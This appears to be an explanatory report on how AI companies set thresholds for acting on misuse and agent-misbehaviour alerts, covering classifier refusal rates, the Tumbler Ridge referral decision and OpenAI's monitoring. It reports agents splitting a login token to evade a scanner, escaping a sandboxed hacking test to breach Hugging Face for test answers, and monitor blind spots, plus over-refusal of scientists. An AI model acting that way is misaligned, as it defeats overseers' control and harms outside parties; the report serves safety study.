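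Smugglers can also exploit nuisance alarms by hiding nuclear material in a load of cat litter, which contains naturally radioactive clay. An officer who correctly identifies the clay as a source of radiation may wave the truck through. The guards at Y-12 made a similar mistake when they attributed the hammering to maintenance work. Because an attacker could have planted the harmless source, the officer also has to check whether it accounts for all of the radiation.

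The United States tried to reduce nuisance alarms by developing scanners that would identify substances on the first pass, but gave up the programme in the early 2010s after problems in testing and disputes about cost. Customs has since adjusted the alarm settings of its existing scanners so that fewer harmless loads set them off. It still scans nearly all truck and container traffic entering the country. No port is publicly known to have caught smuggled bomb material by scanning, so only tests with planted sources can show how much the scanners would miss.

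## How do AI companies decide which signs of misuse to act on?

AI companies monitor how people use their models, looking for users who want help with a weapon, a cyberattack or a murder. Most of the conversations that look dangerous are harmless, so companies check them in stages and require stronger evidence for harsher actions. An automated check can be enough to refuse an answer, but people review a conversation before the company reports it to the police. Companies have published detailed figures on refusals but very little about police reports. In the best-known failure so far, a company decided not to report a user to the police.

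### From a conversation to the police

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. An automated check that uses little computing power scores the exchange while the chatbot is still answering. If the score is high, a stronger and slower model checks the exchange too, and if that model also flags it, the system stops the answer. People don't review the exchange at this stage because the user would have to wait for them.

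OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the maker of ChatGPT handles possible misuse. Classifiers, reasoning models and lists of known abusive files flag conversations or accounts. Trained human reviewers then consider the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Banned users can appeal.

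Reviewers have evidence that a check of a single message lacks. A user who asks which rifle an assassin used may be writing a history essay, and the rest of the conversation will often show whether they are. But people can read only a tiny share of conversations. If a service had 500 million users and its automated checks flagged one in 10,000 of them each month, reviewers would get 50,000 cases. At ten minutes per case, that would be full-time work for about 50 people.

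A better detector can give reviewers less to check without missing more misuse. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that, based on early tests, reviewers would have 48% fewer images to check for roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first figure. Neither figure gives the share of flagged images that show abuse, which could have doubled from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

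### Why each action needs its own threshold

Refusing an answer, banning a user and calling the police depend on different judgements, and a mistake does different harm in each case.

| Action | What the company has to judge | What a mistake does to a harmless user |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an answer | Could this content help someone do serious harm? | They lose one answer |
| Pause an account | Does this user keep returning to violence? | They lose access for a while |
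| Ban an account | Did this user break the rules? | They lose the account unless an appeal succeeds |
| Tell the police | Is this person likely to hurt someone soon? | Police may question or arrest them |

The same conversation can pass one of these tests and fail another. An AI may be right to refuse a novelist who asks for a detailed plan of a massacre, because the plan would work just as well for a murderer. But the novelist is very unlikely to be about to kill someone, so reporting them to the police would be a mistake.

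Under the cost rule, the right threshold for an action also depends on how much harm the action would prevent. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent may prevent most of the harm the user could do with the chatbot's help, in which case a ban adds little. Someone who owns a gun and talks about using it doesn't need the chatbot, so neither a refusal nor a ban does much to stop them. Only somebody who can intervene in person might. A company that treats reporting users to the police as the last and rarest step may therefore set the threshold for reporting too high for the people who are most dangerous offline.

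A company can act on weaker evidence when the action is milder. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. OpenAI pauses accounts for 24 hours when users try to get sexual material involving children, and repeated violations can lead to a longer restriction, a closed account or a report to the police.

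Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Alerts about other dangers seem to be unreliable. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* cites a report by Common Sense Media, a non-profit, which found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

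### How many queries do the classifiers refuse?

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe safeguards to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model generate examples of each. They then trained one classifier to read users' questions and another to read Claude's answers as it writes them, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

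The first version refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, because the researchers had put robustness ahead of everything else. They invited 405 people to search it for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. An estimated 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, but nobody found a method that worked on all ten test questions.

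Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and changed the training data. With the same rules about weapons, the improved version wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of the testers' attacks. Moving a threshold can't reduce both wrongful refusals and missed attacks, so the classifiers must have become better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. The comparison probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the testers had designed their attacks against the first version.

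| System | Share refused, and of what | Evidence of detection |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2025 | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Improved version, 2025 | About 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic | Stopped more of the same testers' attacks |
| Chemical weapons version, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without it, in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Blocked 95% of new test attacks, against 14% without it |
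| Two-stage version, 2026 | 0.05% of a month's queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |

In the chemical weapons test, 0.38 percentage points of 5,000 conversations is only 19 conversations, so the true figure could be quite a bit higher or lower. The 95% is the hit rate against attacks that Anthropic put together itself. Those attacks included methods absent from the training data, but real attackers can keep adapting.

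The researchers set limits on false alarms and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. For example, the classifiers could raise the rate of wrongful refusals by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers didn't weigh the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. A limit like this keeps the product usable, but a company that came to think a miss was ten times worse would have to remember to revise it.

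Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system so that most queries need only one simple check. The system first scores every exchange with a probe, a simple calculation on the activity inside Claude as it answers. This takes very little extra computation because Claude has already done most of it. If the score is high, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In December 2025 the researchers ran this version in the background on live traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier (55,000 per million queries), and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries (500 per million).

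The probe and the second classifier also differed more in their mistakes than two ordinary classifiers did, which is the main requirement for a useful verification layer. Together they performed better against a set of recorded attacks than either did alone.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. Most of that nearly eightfold difference must have causes other than the new design, because a version of the older design refused only 0.073% when they measured it themselves. The 0.38% came from a different classifier with different thresholds, and it was a share of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. The new system's clearest improvement is that it needs only about 3.5% as much extra computing as the older design.

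The 0.05% is a refusal rate, and some of the refused queries were presumably real attempts to get dangerous information. The false alarm rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, which is a twentieth of the rate in the million-event example. But most refusals could still be mistakes. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt and the system caught every one, only 10 of the 500 refusals per million queries would be correct.

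The evidence that the new system is harder to beat is promising but limited. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. If the two systems were equally robust, testers would have found three or four serious weaknesses in the new one on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

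OpenAI's biology monitor, described in 2025, also has two stages, but the first looks for a topic rather than signs of an attack. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of this first stage as a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. Students, doctors and gardeners presumably trigger it often. Nearly all of its flags are therefore harmless by design, and the slower second stage has to do almost all of the sorting of dangerous questions from ordinary ones.

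### Who pays for false flags?

A refusal rate of 0.05% is negligible for most people, but the refusals are not spread evenly across topics. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in wrongful refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

Suppose that working chemists and biologists send 1% of a million queries and receive half of the 500 refusals. Their refusal rate is then 2.5%, about a hundred times that of everyone else. A researcher who asks 40 questions a day would be refused about once a day, probably on the most important question, since the questions closest to the threshold are likely to be about the most dangerous substances.

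Security professionals have the same difficulty. Someone hired to test a bank's defences asks many of the same questions as a thief. If the model refuses the tester and the thief finds the answer elsewhere, the refusal has made the bank less safe. A false flag can do more harm than wasting one person's time, and a company that counts only the annoyed customer will set its threshold for flagging too low.

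Companies have a commercial reason to avoid refusing customers, but refusing a small group of specialists hardly affects the average refusal rate. Anthropic's limits on false alarms used WildChat and a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. A system could meet limits like these and work well for ordinary users but badly for toxicologists. Measuring refusals separately for scientists and security staff would show whether this happens.

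False alarms can also mean that users have to prove who they are. OpenAI estimates from people's behaviour whether they are under 18 and moves those it thinks are minors to a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Constantin reports that adults moved by mistake can get out by confirming their age with an outside company. This is a fairly easy way to correct a false flag, if the user is willing to hand over the information.

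### How verifying users changes the threshold

In an access programme for verified users, a company checks who a customer is and what work they do, then relaxes some restrictions for them. This helps because it splits users into groups with different base rates of misuse.

Suppose a million queries about dangerous pathogens include 100 real attempts to cause harm. Scientists whom the company has verified send half of the queries, including 5 of the real attempts. The detector has a 95% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, as in the million-event example.

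| Group | Queries | Real attempts | Precision | Evidence needed for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.9% | – |
| Verified scientists | 500,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 10 times as strong |
| Everyone else | 500,000 | 95 | 1.8% | About half as strong |

With one threshold for everyone, the system would wrongly refuse about 5,000 queries from verified scientists to stop 5 real attempts. Real attempts are ten times rarer in this group, so the likelihood ratio that justifies a refusal is ten times higher. The system should refuse everyone else more readily, because the company has moved many of the harmless people who ask suspicious questions out of that group. The programme can therefore both reduce wrongful refusals and catch more real attempts.

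The calculation assumes that a miss is equally bad in both groups. It may not be, since a trained biologist with a laboratory could do far more with a dangerous answer than a teenager could. If a miss among verified scientists is ten times as bad, the two effects cancel out and the scientists' threshold should stay where it was. But experts may already know most of what the model would tell them, so refusing them may prevent less harm.

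Verification can miss attackers too, because it confirms a person's identity and employer but not their intentions. A relaxed threshold for verified users also gives attackers a reason to get hold of a verified account, and if they succeeded, the base rate of misuse in the verified group would rise. A company might therefore relax its refusals for verified users but keep records of what they ask, since it knows whom to contact if something looks wrong.

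Independent researchers and students are likely to be at a disadvantage because they may ask the same questions as people at large institutions but find it harder to prove that they have a good reason. They would then face the stricter threshold that applies to everyone without such proof.

Companies can also set a lower threshold for a group they consider more at risk. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when nothing in the conversation suggests violent intent. This makes sense if OpenAI thinks teenagers rarely need the information, so that a wrongful refusal does little harm.

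### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were pupils at the local secondary school. At least 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers concluded that she had broken the rules, but they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral to the police.

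About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the case, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. Some employees saw these as warnings of a real attack and urged senior managers to contact the police, but the managers decided against it.

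There is no evidence of alarm fatigue in the OpenAI case. The detector raised a correct alarm, reviewers read it, and many people debated it, so it was not lost among false alarms. At Target, by contrast, nobody acted on the alarm. OpenAI did act, but it judged the evidence strong enough for a ban and too weak to call the police. More sensitive software or more attentive reviewers would not have changed that decision, but a lower threshold for referring users to the police could have.

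The automated system later missed the attacker's second account. OpenAI tries to detect banned users who open new accounts, but it discovered this one only after the police had named her. A ban can make a dangerous user harder to watch, because the company loses sight of them unless it recognises them when they return.

CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) describes a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT gave the attacker tactical advice. According to the magazine, OpenAI banned her first account after she asked about mass killings with a real shopping mall as the target. If that is accurate, the evidence in June 2025 was more specific than OpenAI's letter suggests. But the magazine did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment.

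O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI found the same account today, it would refer it to the police. Under the revised criteria, a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer an account, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. She also wrote that this work had begun "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI was already reconsidering its threshold before the shooting. A company that lowers its threshold can review the cases it decided under the old one, and depending on when the new criteria took effect, such a review might have led OpenAI to report the account before February. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* quotes a Canadian minister's statement that OpenAI has since reviewed past cases.

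### The case for earlier referral, and the objections

Many people can die if a company fails to report a real attacker, so the cost rule supports reporting people who are probably harmless. If failing to report an attacker is 50 times as bad as making a needless report, the company should tell the police whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2%. A standard of "credible and imminent" planning seems to require much more certainty.

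The police can also find information that the company can't. The Decoder reports that the attacker in this case had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox and had joined online discussions about gun videos. OpenAI saw only what she typed into ChatGPT. An officer could combine a report from OpenAI with records from other platforms, earlier complaints and information about guns in the home. The police would then be checking the case again with independent evidence, so the company would not need to be nearly certain before passing it on.

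This argument depends on what the police do with a report. A mistaken report does little harm if they check their records first and visit only when they find something, but it could do a great deal if they send armed officers to the door. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort supports a duty to report but accepts that the arrival of police can startle people and lead to serious injury. OpenAI had itself raised the risk of police investigating people who may not have broken the law.

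In an invented example, OpenAI bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 5 of them belong to people who will attack somebody. Under a strict rule, it reports 2 of the attackers and 5 harmless users to the police. Under a looser rule, it reports 4 of the attackers and 100 harmless users, so the police receive the conversations of almost 50 more harmless people for each extra attacker reported. Many people would accept that if it prevented a massacre. But reporting an attacker doesn't guarantee that the police will stop them, particularly if the attack is eight months away.

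Reporting users to the police also raises a privacy objection that applies to everyone who uses the service. People tell chatbots about anger and violent thoughts that they may not have told anyone else. If they expect to be reported, some of them will stop, and the chatbot can't then calm them down or direct them to help. Nobody knows how many people would stop, so it is hard to say how much weight the objection deserves. It is strongest when the threshold for reporting is very low, because ordinary users might then have reason to worry.

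The disagreement is about how often flagged users go on to attack someone, how much harm a mistaken report does, and how often the police can prevent an attack once they know about it. The Tumbler Ridge case can't answer these questions, because it shows one person whom OpenAI should have reported but not how many similar users it banned who never hurt anyone. Anyone who judges the threshold from this case alone will tend to set it too low, just as someone who looked only at wrongful arrests would set it too high.

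American law leaves the decision to the companies. As Van Dort explains, the Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but no federal law requires it to, and Canadian law is similar. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell the authorities about suspected threats to life. Van Dort proposes that companies send serious threats to a central tipline, where independent experts would decide which ones the police should see. Companies with reputations to protect would then no longer decide the hard cases, though a legal duty to report could also lead them to send in many weak reports.

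### Referrals and lawsuits since the shooting

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without this information, it is impossible to tell how much the revised criteria have raised the number of referrals, or how many referrals were correct.

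OpenAI says that its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and links to two news reports as evidence. One describes a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His detention therefore began in June, so his case can't be one of the 200.

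His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Police who can't see a chatbot's replies are less likely to recognise a false alarm, because a violent sentence can mean something different if the chatbot had proposed a story or asked a leading question.

Referrals for violence remain rare compared with reports of child sexual exploitation, which American law requires companies to make once they know about the material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026.

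Several governments want courts or lawmakers to influence where OpenAI sets its threshold. British Columbia has sued the company in California for negligence, as have victims' families in a separate case. According to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, the province claims that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by following its reviewers' advice to notify the police. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting them. In September 2026 the province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make it easier to hold AI companies responsible. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT had coached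 users to harm themselves or others.

Outsiders still know little about how OpenAI handled the attacker's account. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered it to hand over documents about its policies and its chatbot's interactions with the attacker, and it has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The Canadian AI Safety Institute is also reviewing OpenAI's practices.

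OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, on violence and how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that the company has not said which figures it will include. To judge the threshold for referrals, readers would need to know how many cases reviewers considered and what police found when they followed up the ones OpenAI reported. Readers would also need some follow-up of the cases OpenAI decided not to report, because any attackers it missed will be among them.

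## What happens to alerts about AI agents that misbehave?

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands on a computer. Developers monitor agents for harmful actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI rarely detects such actions, but it doesn't know how many its monitor missed. Before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, staff had investigated one alert and let the test continue. They had responded to a second alert with fixes that failed within days. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an agent's work if they can't quickly show that a serious alert is false. People who use coding agents get a different kind of alert, a request to approve a command. They approve nearly all of these requests, and in an Anthropic test, people approved most of the dangerous ones too.

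### How agents differ from conversations

An AI agent can do harm itself, sometimes within seconds, while a chatbot's answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, which leaves time for a reviewer to read the conversation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 computing units at once and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automated check blocked the commands before they ran, but an alert to a human reviewer would probably have come too late.

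Agents also work in long sequences of steps, each of which can look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login token, so the model disguised the token by splitting it into pieces that the scanner didn't recognise. A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss this, while one that waits for the whole sequence may raise the alarm too late.

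On the other hand, the monitor can often read an agent's reasoning, whereas a company looking for misuse can't read a human user's thoughts. In this case, the model had written openly that it was trying to get around the scanner.

An AI agent's operator is often its developer. If the company stops its own test by mistake, it loses only time and computing power, whereas reporting a harmless user to the police wrongs that person. The lower stakes of a false alarm should make it easier to act on weak evidence. But the staff who would have to stop the test may also want its results, and the harm from a missed incident may fall on outsiders. Some tests also ask agents to behave like hackers, so staff expect activity that looks like an attack.

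### OpenAI's first five months of alerts

In March 2026 OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of its end. It rates suspicious behaviour by severity and passes those cases to people.

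In five months the system read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as scheming, the sustained pursuit of a hidden goal. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, or one in 30,000 sessions if there were 30 million. A small team could investigate that many, so overload seems unlikely.

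The count of zero covers only alerts, so the monitor may have missed incidents. If agents had misbehaved in the most serious way five times, a monitor with a hit rate of 50% would have had a 3% chance of missing all five, and one with a hit rate of 20% would have had a 33% chance. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real work. The counts also don't give the monitor's precision, because they don't include how many of the alerts from real work were correct.

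OpenAI did have some evidence about misses. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, and others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and an agent that hid its behaviour from the monitor might have hidden it from them too. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI says the test was easier than real monitoring in several respects.

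Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, but that could still be up to 30,000 sessions out of 30 million. The gap was much larger in research, which includes training and testing new models. In its technical report on the July breach, which began in one of those tests, OpenAI writes that it had focused this kind of monitoring on coding by its staff and not on research.

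Later searches have found at least one serious miss. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, 54 days later, when it reviewed its models' past activity. The Australian authorities said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data. It isn't clear whether that agent was monitored, so the case can't be used to estimate the March system's hit rate.

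### The alerts around the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security weaknesses, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice that something was wrong.

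| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | They traced it to the hacking test and advised that stopping the test was not required |
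| 5 July | A monitoring system raised an alert after an internal server failed | They took the server offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The breach itself, with no alert at OpenAI in the published timeline | – |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests inside OpenAI's own systems | They began stopping the test that day and linked it to the breach on 20 July |

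The alert of 27 June was correct. Unlike the guard at Y-12, who silenced an alarm without looking, staff investigated it and found the right cause, but they underestimated how serious it was. The network scan may have seemed less alarming because it came from a test in which agents were supposed to attack things, but finding the source of an alarm doesn't show that the activity behind it is harmless.

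OpenAI doesn't blame alarm fatigue for the decision. But its report doesn't give the number of alerts its on-call staff had been receiving, so outsiders can't rule out that earlier false alarms influenced the staff. An error of judgement alone is enough to explain the decision.

Staff took the alert of 5 July more seriously. They found that agents had gained administrator control of a server that supplied software packages to the test environment. They rebuilt the server, removed a password that many agents shared, and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Early on 8 July, within about a day of the tests resuming, agents reached the internet again, and they later escaped through another previously unknown flaw. The fixes had closed some routes, but the agents still faced the same test. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks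 were a major reason why agents looked for ways out.

Information also got lost between alerts. OpenAI says the June responders had traced the scan to agents using the server as an improvised message board. But it acknowledges in its summary of the incident that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not know the message board existed. Forbidden internet access, a network scan and the takeover of a server look much worse together than separately. The staff seem to have judged each alert more or less alone, which is the same mistake as judging an agent by single actions.

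Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the breach itself set off an alarm at the company. The alert of 19 July came six days after the breach had ended, and concerned other agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff then found login details that Hugging Face recognised from its own investigation, which it had made public on 16 July. OpenAI missed the breach partly because, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports, its monitors for misbehaving models were not running on these tests. The alerts came from more general security tools, which could detect a network scan but not an agent's plan to cheat.

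Stopping the test on 27 June might have revealed the takeover of the server eight days sooner. But if staff had then made the same fixes and resumed the test, the agents would probably have found another way out, as they did in July. To prevent the breach, OpenAI would have had to keep the test paused until it had a much more secure environment or understood why its agents kept trying to leave. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, is stronger than OpenAI's own wording, which was that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

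### Pause unless the alert is false

In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a rule for its most serious alerts, such as those about an agent that crosses a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages staff at any hour. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers.

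Under the rule, staff have to decide whether there is enough reason to continue, whereas in June they had to decide whether there was enough reason to stop. Knowing that a network scan came from a hacking test would no longer be enough reason to continue, because it doesn't show that the flag is false. The rule would have helped in June only if the monitoring system had rated the scan as one of the most serious alerts.

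The burden of the rule depends on how often serious flags are false. Thirty million sessions in five months is about 200,000 a day. Suppose staff spend the full half hour on each false flag and still can't settle a quarter of them.

| Share of sessions with a false serious flag | Pages a day | Staff time a day | Needless pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 6 minutes | 1 every 20 days |
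| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 hour | 1 every 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 10 hours | 5 a day |

A needless pause does little harm if it stops one coding session, but it can be expensive if it stops the training of a large model. If a company has ten training runs and each pause stops one of them for eight hours, five pauses a day would waste a sixth of its training time. One pause every 20 days would waste less than 0.2%.

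The March figures suggest that false flags of the highest severity are very rare in ordinary coding, since no real session raised one. They are probably more common in training and in hacking tests, where agents often do things that resemble an attack. OpenAI has not published how many pages or pauses have occurred since the rule began.

Frequent false flags could also cause a cry-wolf effect among the staff. Responders woken at three in the morning have a reason to declare a flag false, because everyone can then go back to bed and a colleague's experiment keeps running. The word "conclusively" is meant to prevent such hasty decisions, but half an hour isn't long to reconstruct what an agent did over several days. The automatic stop helps if nobody answers, but it doesn't prevent someone from dismissing a real flag too quickly. OpenAI could check for this by having other staff reopen some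 of the flags that responders declared false.

### Results since September

The monitoring system worked well in a real incident on 20 September 2026, but the response was slow. An agent in a training run reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. According to Mediafax, the monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff should have paused the run within about 50 minutes of the agent's first contact with the chatbot. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, which cites the magazine Fortune, reports that the run's automatic stop mechanism had failed and engineers had to stop it by hand.

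OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in the same way. The monitor had rated the severity of some of them too low. Mediafax also reports that OpenAI found some alerts had been misinterpreted. When an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, this had been taken as a sign that it hadn't reached the internet, although its requests had gone out. The 30-minute rule can't catch such mistakes because it applies only to alerts that already have a high rating.

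A correct alert can also lead to a far longer stop than the rule requires. After the September incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its most advanced models while it improved their containment. After an earlier two-week pause, Sam Altman said OpenAI had also moved a lot of computing power to its new monitoring systems, as quoted by the blog thezvi.

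OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes an expanded monitor with four layers. Each layer examines fewer cases than the one before, using more computing power.

1. Simple classifiers look for worrying patterns in the activity inside the model. OpenAI accepts false alarms here in order to avoid misses.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and use of tools.
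3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the whole history and run code to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the agent's history with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

The last layer is the most promising because network logs don't depend on what the agent wrote. In September, they could have shown that requests had left the test environment, even though the agent had not found what it was searching for.

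OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the first layer clears to the second. If the first layer missed 20 incidents and the later layers recognised every one that reached them, there would be a 64% chance of catching at least one this way. The sample also allows a rough estimate of total misses, since each miss found in it represents about 20 in the traffic. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the most sensitive work (advanced training runs and internal coding) goes directly to the reviewing model, which checks it at the end of each turn. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

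OpenAI tested the new monitor on a recording of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no one has published an independent validation of this result. OpenAI had studied the incident closely before the test, so the monitor may do worse on kinds of misbehaviour that its designers haven't seen. A replay of one real incident also can't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise on an ordinary day.

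Even if the result is right, 30 hours of warning would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and the alert of 27 June had already given them two weeks.

### Users who approve almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Each request works like an alarm, because it interrupts a person to check something that is nearly always harmless. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic article from earlier in 2026, reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August, they approved 97%.

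A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic therefore ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

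The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as they saw more requests, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like alarm fatigue, though part of the drop could be because people who approve everything without reading get through more requests. Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have picked up the habit of approving requests in their ordinary work.

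The test probably makes people look more careless than they are at work. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and a dangerous command in somebody else's test environment may not have worried them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make an automated check the default. But the behaviour of real users is consistent with the result. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, and about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without a request.

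Users are much more critical when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's design rather than its safety, but they show that people read what an agent proposes when requests are few and each one covers something they care about.

### How good is the automated check?

Since August 2026, "auto mode" has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several Anthropic plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. In this mode, a classifier instead of the user judges the riskier actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a wrong decision.

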